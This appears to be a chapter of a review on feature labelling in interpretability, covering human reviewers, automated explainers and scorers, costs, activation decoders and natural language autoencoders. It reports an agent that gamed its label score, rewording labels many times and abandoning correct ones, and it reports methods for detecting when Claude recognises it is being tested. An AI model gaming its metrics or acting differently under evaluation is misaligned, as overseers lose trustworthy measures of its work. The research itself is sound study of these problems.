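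Reviewers who find a real pattern still have to name it, and people choose different words. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) measured this for writing style in *Sampling Reveals Style*. They had a model write 30 replies to the same prompt, averaged its activations over each reply, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions along which these averages varied most. They then steered the model both ways along each direction and had a small Llama model name the difference between the two resulting texts in exactly one word, such as "formality".

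Separately, eight people read 20 prompts and listed up to five style controls they would like for each. They listed 3.9 on average, and their agreement in meaning was only 47.2%. The researchers then checked how many of the machine's labels matched a control someone had requested. The share was highest for Qwen3.5-4B, at 72.8%, and lowest for DeepSeek-7B-Chat, at 35.3%. When the same procedure was applied to the text of Qwen's replies, without the model's activations, 38.4% of the labels matched.

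These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. The researchers used a program that scores how similar two phrases are, with 1 for an exact match, and accepted any pair that scored at least 0.65, so "snarkiness" could match "sarcasm". In one run with Qwen, 80% of labels matched at a threshold of 0.40, 62.5% at 0.65, and 25% when the words had to be identical. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that 0.65 is a compromise and not a natural cut-off. The study used eight annotators and 20 prompts, so the results could also change noticeably with different people.

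This measure has a deeper problem for unsupervised discovery, because it would count a real style found by the search as a mistake if none of the eight people had thought of it. DeepSeek's main directions mostly concerned the structure and format of its replies. An accurate label for one of these would have failed, because the researchers had asked people about style. Precision here measures how well the findings match people's expectations, but an unsupervised search is meant to go beyond them.

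A one-word label also limits what the machine's output can convey. In the study's example, the label "formality" leaves out that the formal version is also much longer and more pompous. Although the same eight people had often disagreed about which words to use, they were mostly content with the labels they were given. When they later rated how well those labels described the steered texts, 75.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

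*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides stronger evidence that people accept suggestions. In a preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers assigned themes from a fixed list to quotes from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without help, people assigned 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned to the same quotes. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, they assigned 81% to 87%. The number of quotes given one rare theme, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 to 19.

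GPT-4's suggestions made people more confident but no faster. People took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with the suggestions and 54 without them, though some of the extra time went on answering a question about the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five people assigned rose from 8% to as much as 38% with the suggestions. Agreement between reviewers is much weaker evidence that a label is right if they have all read the same suggestion.

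Suggested labels can sway experts too, though perhaps less than they sway crowdworkers. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for checking machine-written labels and reports a trial with three interpretability researchers. One read the suggested labels before the examples. For one feature, this expert rejected the label "missing" after finding few examples that fitted, then reversed the decision after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert made similar reversals on two other features. The two experts who read the examples first made none.

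One of the experts also found patterns in spelling easier to overlook than patterns in meaning. Another found a feature for words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", that was not active on "state" because a second feature covered that word. The machine-written labels for both features were accurate, and the expert noticed the odd division between them only when reading their examples side by side.

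Some people also see patterns more readily than others. In the BERT study, one annotator recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions, while another recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions.

An easy remedy is to have reviewers read the examples and write down their own guess before they see a suggestion. This reduces the influence of other people's words, but reviewers are still limited to the words they already know.

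### Approval without use

A reviewer may approve a label because it sounds informative, then find that it doesn't help. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. They trained a Qwen3 model on the game for 25 rounds and looked for changes in its behaviour. They produced hypotheses about these changes in three ways:

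- A language model summarised the transcripts of 900 games, first one by one and then in batches. A second model read the batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses, such as "increasing diplomatic deception".
- A separate reader model, Gemma 3 27B, processed the transcripts with an SAE of about 262,000 features. The researchers kept features whose activity rose or fell over the course of training, and had a language model label them.
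- A language model rated how interesting each labelled feature was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped those below 3 and had the model group the rest by behaviour and context. Four features about empires and royal titles became one hypothesis about a Napoleonic persona.

Grouping features saves reading and can reveal patterns among features that mean little alone. The filter for interest could have discarded useful features, but leaving it out barely changed how many groups passed the later tests.

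Three developers of the game environment then rated 54 hypotheses: all 14 from the summariser, 20 groups and 20 single features. They saw the hypotheses in random order and didn't know which method had produced each one. For each hypothesis, they answered yes or no to whether they would want to explore it further, which the study calls helpfulness, and whether they could apply it clearly to new examples.

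The researchers next tested whether the hypotheses were useful. They asked a language model judge to tell a 250-token excerpt from early in training from one late in training, with and without the hypothesis. They later gave people a similar test.

| Source of hypothesis | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable | Helped the judge | People scored above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
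| Grouped features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The experts liked the summariser's hypotheses most, but the judge found them the least useful. The experts may have been primed to like them, because their instructions gave strategic deception as an example of a helpful hypothesis and the summariser tended to propose broad strategies of this kind.

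But the judge test favours SAE features. If a hypothesis predicted that a behaviour would increase, the researchers paired a random early excerpt with a late one chosen because the feature was active in it. Suppose the model mentions Napoleon in 5% of excerpts throughout training. A judge told that such mentions increase would nearly always pick the right excerpt, even though nothing had changed. The trends are probably real, because the researchers selected the features for their correlation with training. The test mainly measures whether a reader can recognise the behaviour in 250 tokens, and a strategy that unfolds over a whole game rarely fits in an excerpt that short.

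Two other figures suggest the gap between the summariser and SAE features is smaller than it looks. When both excerpts were drawn at random, the summariser's hypotheses improved the judge's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on average, and those from features by 7.0. The paper also lists three example hypotheses for each method, but only the examples from grouped features show a statistically significant improvement, so it is hard to tell which three of the summariser's 14 hypotheses passed.

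The second user study involved 32 volunteers and 18 hypotheses, each with five pairs of excerpts. Each volunteer judged five pairs without a hypothesis and the same five with one, which took about ten minutes. The volunteers gave 277 answers in total. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Some hypotheses seemed to help a lot. Accuracy was 100% with one about dividing the map into spheres of influence, 89% with one about a growing focus on Germany, and 83% with one about imperial role-play. Others seemed to reduce accuracy, which fell to 25% with "increasing diplomatic deception" and to zero with "decreasing tool friction", which predicted fewer problems with the game's commands. People may have picked the excerpt that showed the behaviour even when the hypothesis was that it became rarer. Several pairs for a hypothesis about foreign languages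 contained no foreign language, so there was nothing to recognise.

Accuracy averaged 48.5% over all 18 hypotheses, almost exactly the same as with no hypothesis. It averaged 57% for grouped features and 32% for the summariser.

The results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain because each had only about eight answers, so chance alone would typically move the score by about 18 percentage points. The researchers also compared every hypothesis with the overall baseline of 48%, so a hypothesis whose five pairs happened to be misleading would look harmful even if it had no effect. The low average for the summariser is harder to dismiss as chance, but it rests on only 30 pairs of excerpts. The study is good evidence that expert approval doesn't guarantee usefulness, and weaker evidence that the hypotheses harmed anyone's understanding.

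A hypothesis may also be useful without helping people sort excerpts. Yan and colleagues added ten of the grouped hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score rose by 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006 from only ten games with the hypotheses and ten without. However, if the spreads they give are standard deviations, the p-value should be just above 0.05.

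### Whether the remedies are enough

Blinding prevents reviewers from favouring a method they helped to build, but it can't remove a preference they share, as the Diplomacy experts showed. A language model's ratings predicted the experts' verdict on helpfulness for 95% of the grouped hypotheses, so it isn't hard to produce labels that experts will approve.

Having several reviewers helps more, though partly for a mundane reason. The three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues each spent about two hours making between 138 and 168 judgements, at roughly half a minute to a minute each. At $70 an hour, their work cost about $430. A program then used each expert's judgements to sort all 16,384 features into five categories, such as "well explained" and "noisy". The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

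| Judgements used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from experts reading more features. Across the three sessions, replacing the program's guesses with another expert's judgements added a net 158 correct answers, while majority voting added a net nine. Each expert's own judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The program's extensions of those judgements scored only 0.23 to 0.29, though on features that were harder than average.

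One of the researchers decided the correct answers, spending eight hours on 233 features and consulting a language model's reasoning before settling each one. The scores therefore measure agreement with a careful colleague who may have been susceptible to the same kind of suggestion.

Prediction tests come closest to measuring whether a label is useful, but they are slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% accuracy, a test needs about 47 answers per hypothesis. At a minute per answer, as in the Diplomacy study, that takes 47 minutes, compared with the five minutes assumed earlier for writing a label. Testing all 29 grouped hypotheses would take about 23 hours, or a day or two for a small team. Testing a dictionary of 262,144 features would take about 100 working years. People could therefore test a shortlist properly, but would still need triage to choose it.

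Some findings are specific enough for a program to check by counting. Yan and colleagues rewarded their model for each message it sent during certain phases of the game, and one feature showed that the model was sending more and more duplicates. While investigating this, they noticed it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A simple text search confirmed both trends.

Other labels need a reader's judgement, and language models may be able to supply much of it. For *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions about when features would be active, using the same kind of labels as GPT-5-mini. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time. That figure could overstate the agreement if the features were inactive on most of the passages, since anyone who always predicted inactivity would also do well. The scores people gave the labels had a correlation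 of 0.74 with the model's.

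## Using language models to write and score labels

One language model, called the explainer, can read passages on which a feature is active and write a label for it. A second model, called the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in text the explainer hasn't seen. A program can then compare these predictions with the feature's actual activity, so no person has to read the passages or the label.

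Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed this method in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues released a version cheap enough to use on millions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

### Labelling one feature

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the process with a feature that responds to the idea of going back. A program runs the language model over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. For this feature, the active passages include "will contractively return", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The program cuts each passage to 32 tokens, puts markers around the active tokens, and lists their activation strengths after the passage.

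The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 of these passages and an instruction to describe concisely what they have in common. Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also mentions returns and reversals. The scorer then reads this label and a mixture of other passages. It should predict that the feature is active on 'The term "regression" was' and inactive on "kindergarten, first, second".

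The markers matter because the passages may have little else in common. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature active on "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Without markers, an explainer might not notice that each passage contains an idiom. Bills and colleagues had listed the tokens one per line with a number beside each, but Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that explainers struggled with this format.

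The explainer can't label a feature if the text sample doesn't activate it. In one Gemma 2 dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. This was partly due to the choice of text, since only 1% were never active on a sample closer to the SAE's training data. The passages are also short, and Paulo and colleagues expect poor labels for features that depend on longer stretches of text. These could include a feature for a plan that unfolds over a whole conversation.

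### Scoring a label

In the original scoring method, called simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is at every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions *s* and the true activations *a*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2\,\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test each label on only a few passages, mostly ones where the feature is strongly active. Choi and colleagues use the 20 passages with the strongest activity and five random ones. With so few other passages in the test, a label that is too broad can easily score well. For example, "stop" would probably score well as a label for the feature that is active on that word only after "don't" or "won't".

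Detection is simpler, because the scorer only says whether a whole passage activates the feature. EleutherAI tests each label on five passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range and 20 random inactive ones. The score is the balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages recognised}}{50} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{20}\right)$$

A scorer that always answered "active" would be right on 71% of the passages, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Detection covers weak activations as well as strong ones, but it doesn't test whether the label identifies the right word within a passage. Random inactive passages also rarely reveal that a label is too broad.

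In fuzzing, the scorer sees active passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. In EleutherAI's version, five of every seven passages have correct marks and the other two have marks on random inactive tokens. The label "stop" could get a perfect score, because every passage is active and the correct marks are always on "stop". EleutherAI also inspected some features by hand and found that the scorer accepted most of the correct marks but failed to reject the incorrect ones, even though those were random.

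In generation scoring, a language model reads the label and writes ten passages that should activate the feature. The score is the number that do. The broad label would score low, since most sentences containing "stop" wouldn't activate the feature. But the narrow label "stop after don't" could score ten out of ten while missing every case of "won't". EleutherAI tried the method on 300 labels and found that many didn't produce passages that activated the feature, although the cause may sometimes be the model writing the passages rather than the label.

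All four methods test when a feature is active. Intervention scoring instead tests what strengthening it does. The scorer reads text that the model wrote with the feature strengthened, and text that it wrote normally, and calculates how probable the label *z* is after each:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If the label is typically ten times as probable after the steered text, *S* is ln 10, or about 2.3. A very strong intervention can score well just by making the model repeat one word forever, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. In their tests, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One such feature makes Gemma 2 write words associated with reputation,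 but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. However, the intervention score doesn't measure when a feature is active in normal use.

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels described passages that activated the features. The table compares these ratings with the automatic scores. The costs shown are for testing each label on 100 passages, with Llama 70B as the scorer for the first three methods. The fourth method, embedding, uses a small model to measure how similar the label is to passages that do and don't activate the feature.

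| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores agree best with human ratings, and fuzzing costs a fifth as much as simulation. But the human raters also judged labels against passages that activated the feature, so their ratings may not penalise broad labels either. A careful test would combine at least detection, fuzzing and generation, and add an intervention score for causal claims.

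### Which examples the explainer sees

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also responds weakly to other landmarks, so its label would depend on which examples the explainer read. An explainer that read only the strongest examples would probably write "Golden Gate Bridge", while one that read examples from the whole range of activation strengths might write "bridges and famous landmarks", which has better recall but lower precision.

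Paulo and colleagues measured this trade-off on more than 500 features, testing each label on 100 inactive passages and on ten active ones from each tenth of the range. Labels written from the strongest examples made it easier to rule out inactive passages but harder to recognise active ones, especially weakly active ones. Labels written from examples across the whole range were more accurate overall, but some were too vague to mean much.

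The narrowness wouldn't have shown up if the researchers had also tested the labels on the strongest examples, as simulation studies often do. Choi and colleagues used the strongest examples both to write and to test labels, and acknowledge that some behaviours they wanted to understand depended on weaker activity.

Other choices mattered less. More examples raised the scores slightly. Larger explainers did better up to a point, but labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help much, and EleutherAI found that it led models to dwell on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

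### Choosing and revising labels

Once scoring takes little effort, a program can generate several labels and keep the best. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, did this for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. For one neuron, five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08, so a single attempt would probably have produced a useless label. The best label described word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while one of the lowest-scoring labels was about technical documents.

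To reduce the cost, they trained a small model to act as the scorer, then trained an explainer on the labels that scored best. The final labels were the best of 25 attempts and cost about $0.046 per neuron, or $21,000 in total. These labels averaged 0.61 on simulation, against 0.55 for human-written labels. The difference may partly reflect the selection, which favours labels that suit the score.

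An agent can gather evidence about a feature that generating more labels wouldn't provide. It writes its own test passages, runs them through the model, and revises the label when the feature doesn't respond as expected. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) tests such agents on SAE features that are difficult to interpret, and reports that their labels predicted the features' activity 7.7% more accurately than labels from existing methods. One feature had seemed opaque to the researchers until an agent found that it was active on tokens expressing conceptual parallels. This suggests that studies that judge features from one look at a set of examples may underestimate how many features people could understand.

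*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar system called InterpAgent. For each proposed label, it writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It then ranks the competing labels on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activity between the two sets of passages. The agent looks for the measures with the weakest scores and proposes revisions, usually for up to four rounds. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as having several meanings.

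The researchers compared the revised labels with the one the same model wrote at its first attempt, using features from the Gemma 2 family.

| Model writing the labels | Features | First label ranked best | A revised label ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These percentages are weak evidence that a typical revision improves on the first label, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently beats a single attempt. The first label competed against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and the result for GPT-4o mini is well below it. The figure expected by chance would be lower if the revisions resembled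 each other, and closer to half if all four were near-copies of one label.

Individual cases are more persuasive. One feature's first label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but passages written to fit it activated the feature no more than the controls did. The agent found that the feature responds to informal French. Average activity was 2.5 standard deviations higher on passages written to fit the best revised label than on controls. For another revised label, also about informal French in discussions of technology, the difference was −0.7, so a test with 24 passages can give very different results for labels that mean almost the same thing.

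InterpAgent can also search for features, but someone has to supply prompts sorted into groups, such as Spanish versus other languages. In a test on five language families, its statistical search returned 8,353 candidates and a language model judge kept 69. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that fully unsupervised discovery is still future work.

### Costs

In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Most of the saving came from replacing simulation with cheaper ways of scoring the labels.

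Testing labels can cost far more than writing them. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, writing a million labels costs $200, but a detection test with 100 passages per label adds about $5,900. A team with a small budget might therefore be tempted to skip the tests.

In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's figures for May 2026, a single attempt at a label with GPT-4o mini cost $0.0002 and took seven seconds, while the agent's full procedure cost $0.0061 and took about three minutes. They estimate that the agent would cost $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. This is probably too low, because the same calculation gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, about a third of the measured $0.0061.

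Labelling the live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would take people 490 working years. At these rates, using language models would cost about $2,300 with single attempts, $71,000 with the cheap agent and at least $1.5 million with the expensive one. The price of a first label is therefore no longer an obstacle, although a company might still hesitate to pay for careful testing of every feature in every layer.

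### Describing activations without examples

Some newer systems skip the examples and train a language model to read activations directly. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question and recorded the model's activations. Another model wrote questions and answers about the instruction's effects, such as how the assistant would speak. They trained a copy of the original model, called the decoder, to answer these questions from the activations. They often withheld the activations from the instruction itself so that the decoder couldn't read the instruction off them. The training set had 16,732 items.

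To test the decoder, they told Llama 3 8B to pretend to be one of 25 scientists, none of whom appeared in the decoder's training. The decoder received activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4, the baseline, received the whole conversation. The decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4. On an easier list that included fictional characters and politicians, its lead was only 2.7 points.

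The researchers also tested six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. The decoder averaged 70%, compared with 38% for simple classifiers trained separately on each kind. But the decoder is a language model, so it could identify Italy from an activation and supply "the euro" from its own training. The result therefore shows that the decoder can identify what an activation is about, but not that the activation contains the answer.

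In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained similar question-answering models on a wider range of tasks and found that each added dataset improved them. But these models are hard to evaluate, because an activation also carries information about the surrounding text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a model can reconstruct that text and answer from it as any reader would. This concern is realistic, because in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a small model trained to recover text from activations outperformed describers built to match the larger models that produced the activations.

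A question also tells the model what to look for, which makes these systems better suited to supervised searches. SAEVerbalizer needs no question. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, take a feature's direction *v*, add it to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation, and train the later layers to respond with the feature's label:

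$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

*n* is the average length of the activations at that point, so *α* sets the strength of the direction relative to them. The researchers used an *α* of 0.2 and found that values from 0.1 to 1 worked about as well.

The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public library of features with machine-written labels. Meng and colleagues kept only the labels that a language model judged specific and well supported by the examples. They tested the system on features it hadn't seen, and another language model judged whether its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's. One of the three test sets contained early features, those near the start of the dictionary, which this type of SAE prioritises in training.

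| Training labels | 1,000 features, standard filter | 1,000 features, strict filter | 200 early features, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The untrained model is a very weak baseline, and comparing a label with a machine-written one doesn't prove the label right or wrong. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but SAEVerbalizer's label is "forever", the word that consistently activates the feature most. The filters also removed features without a clear pattern, so the results provide little evidence of how the system handles such features.

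SAEVerbalizer could still let a team label a new SAE's features without collecting examples again. When Meng and colleagues applied it without retraining to a different SAE on the same layer, agreement was between 56% and 66%, so many of the labels might be usable. It could also label a feature that never activates in the text sample, because every feature has a direction. Nobody has shown that such labels are reliable, since the reference labels all came from features with examples.

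### Describing an activation in English

SAEVerbalizer needs existing labels for training, and LatentQA needs questions with known answers. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) needs neither, because one network compresses activations into a few concepts and another uses them to predict the text that follows. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, use ordinary English instead of a dictionary.

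Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

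$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Guessing the average activation every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Before this stage, the researchers train both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reward doesn't require the paragraphs to be readable or true. They stay readable mainly because training starts from Claude's summaries and penalises the model for drifting too far.

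The descriptions helped Anthropic explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, and before the user's message contained any plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with untranslated replies. An activation oracle only answers the questions it is given, and the researchers would probably not have thought to ask about the user's native language.

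The researchers also used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude knew it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test itself. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Steering Claude towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction. But on an evaluation involving blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens didn't include the relevant passage.

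Many details in the descriptions are false. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than specific claims, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more often true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by other means. These checks only cover claims about the text, though, and a user can't look up whether a claim about the model's private reasoning is true.

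In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal things a model can't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so this advantage may be smaller for stronger models.

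They also let the verbalizer read 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, and briefly rewarded true claims at the end of training. These changes made the descriptions more accurate and raised scores on most tests, but not on the test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on every test rose over the first 100 rounds of training, but those for a book's period and for hidden steps in mathematics later fell, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may drop information that is useful to an auditor in favour of details that help the reconstructor.

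These descriptions remove the need to label features, but they take a long time to read. Each one covers a single activation in about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 3.75 million words, or 250 hours of reading. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, which at the largest window would cut the reading to about an hour. Averaging made it easier to notice that a model had invented a result, as long as the window was no longer than the invented passage. But averaging made it harder to find a secret word that a model had learned to hide, because the word appeared mostly in descriptions of activations from the start of the model's reply.

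## Whether machine-written labels can be trusted

Language models can now label every feature in a dictionary and score each label. Taking a high score to mean that researchers understand a feature assumes that better labels get higher scores and that the feature reflects something the model has learned. There is evidence against both assumptions.

### People, an agent and the standard pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared machine-written labels with human ones in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. As a baseline, they used Delphi, EleutherAI's software for labelling and scoring features, to label the first 50 features in a Gemma 2 dictionary of about 16,000. They then checked each label by hand. To pass, a label had to account for most of the feature's activity, be short, hold up on edge cases and weak activations, have a clear scope, and mention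 any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen labels (38%) failed.

| Type of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input, though the feature is mainly about the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates a next word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
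| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about dates and times in event announcements |

Only two of the 50 labels were false, so the 38% partly reflects a demanding standard. The seven output-centred features are a bigger worry for safety, because their labels leave out what the features make the model do.

The researchers built an agent to avoid these failures. It could look at weak activations, write its own test passages, steer the model and revise its label. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labelling the whole dictionary would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000. Human interpretability experts also wrote labels, and they too could try prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the labels for both Delphi and the agent and also did the scoring. The table gives average scores on the 27 features that Delphi, the agent and the experts all labelled.

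| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

Guessing would score about 50% on detection, so the experts' labels seem hardly better than no label. People may be worse than machines at labelling. They may miss patterns or see ones that aren't there, and human labels also scored lower than machine labels in the study of Llama neurons by Choi and colleagues. Alternatively, the experts' labels may have been more accurate, but their careful qualifications confused the scorer.

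For one of the 27 features, Delphi's label was just the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which scored 59%, said that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

Any passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's longer one, so a careful reader would sort passages differently under the two labels only where "thus far" or "to date" appeared. The longer label should have scored at least as well if the expert was right about those phrases, and only slightly worse if not, because randomly chosen inactive passages hardly ever contain either phrase. Assuming that both labels were tested on similar passages, most of the fall from 97.5% to 59% must come from the way Haiku applied the longer label.

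Another expert label, about grammatical words used in unusual ways, scored 30.5%, although it worked when the researchers tested it by hand. An uninformative label should score about 50%, so a score this far below chance suggests that Haiku connected the label with the passages but in reverse.

The embedding scores also support the second reading. The embedding test doesn't require a model to apply a label's conditions, and the experts scored within two percentage points of the machines on it. This support is weak because embedding scores agreed least with people's ratings in the tests by Paulo and colleagues.

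The second reading therefore explains at least part of the gap, but 27 features and one inexpensive scorer aren't enough to show how much. A stronger scorer might handle qualifications better. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' labels better by their five criteria, but the experts wrote the labels to meet those criteria. A more informative test would have people predict a feature's activity from each label without knowing who wrote it.

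The researchers also suggest that the features themselves may limit the scores. They grouped features by the share of activity that falls on a single token. The best label for each feature averaged 91.6% where this share was at least half, and 76.7% where it was below a tenth. Each group had only five features, but scattered activity is plausibly harder to summarise. The experts' low scores are weak evidence for this, since an expert label scored 59% on a feature where 97.5% was possible.

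### Optimising for the score

The agent could see its scores while it worked, and it began to optimise for them. In one run it tested four theories over five rounds, then stopped investigating and reworded its label 45 times for a gain of about 2%. In several runs it reached a correct label partway through and finished with a worse one. Steering the model was the best way to recognise output-centred features, but the agent rarely did it because the results didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one outperformed both the agent and Delphi.

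This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise for it. McCann expects optimising for detection scores to make labels more generic. Distinguishing a feature from its neighbours doesn't raise the score, so the optimisation doesn't encourage an explainer to include distinguishing details. As a simple correction, McCann proposes dividing each detection score by the number of features with the same label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", which 101 features share, would fall to about 0.009. But the correction only counts identical labels, so an explainer could avoid it by adding a different meaningless word to each one.

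Optimising for a score can damage anything else that the score leaves out. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with 80 artificial features, each strongly active on some kinds of scene, less active on others and inactive on the rest. One label gave these levels correctly, and another swapped the strong and weaker levels. Both labels predict activity in the same scenes, so a scorer that only checks whether the feature is active cannot distinguish them.

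Many labelling systems now choose among candidate labels by score. Choi and colleagues, for example, kept the highest-scoring of 25 labels for each neuron. Some of the improvement in score will come from better labels and some from labels that happen to suit the scorer, and the same score can't be used to tell the two apart.

A second kind of test can help. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses feature activations to guide its explainer's training, but also tests the labels on the model's output. A judge matches labels to steered text, much as in the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. A label that only predicts activations better would have no particular advantage in this test.

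### Scores without labels

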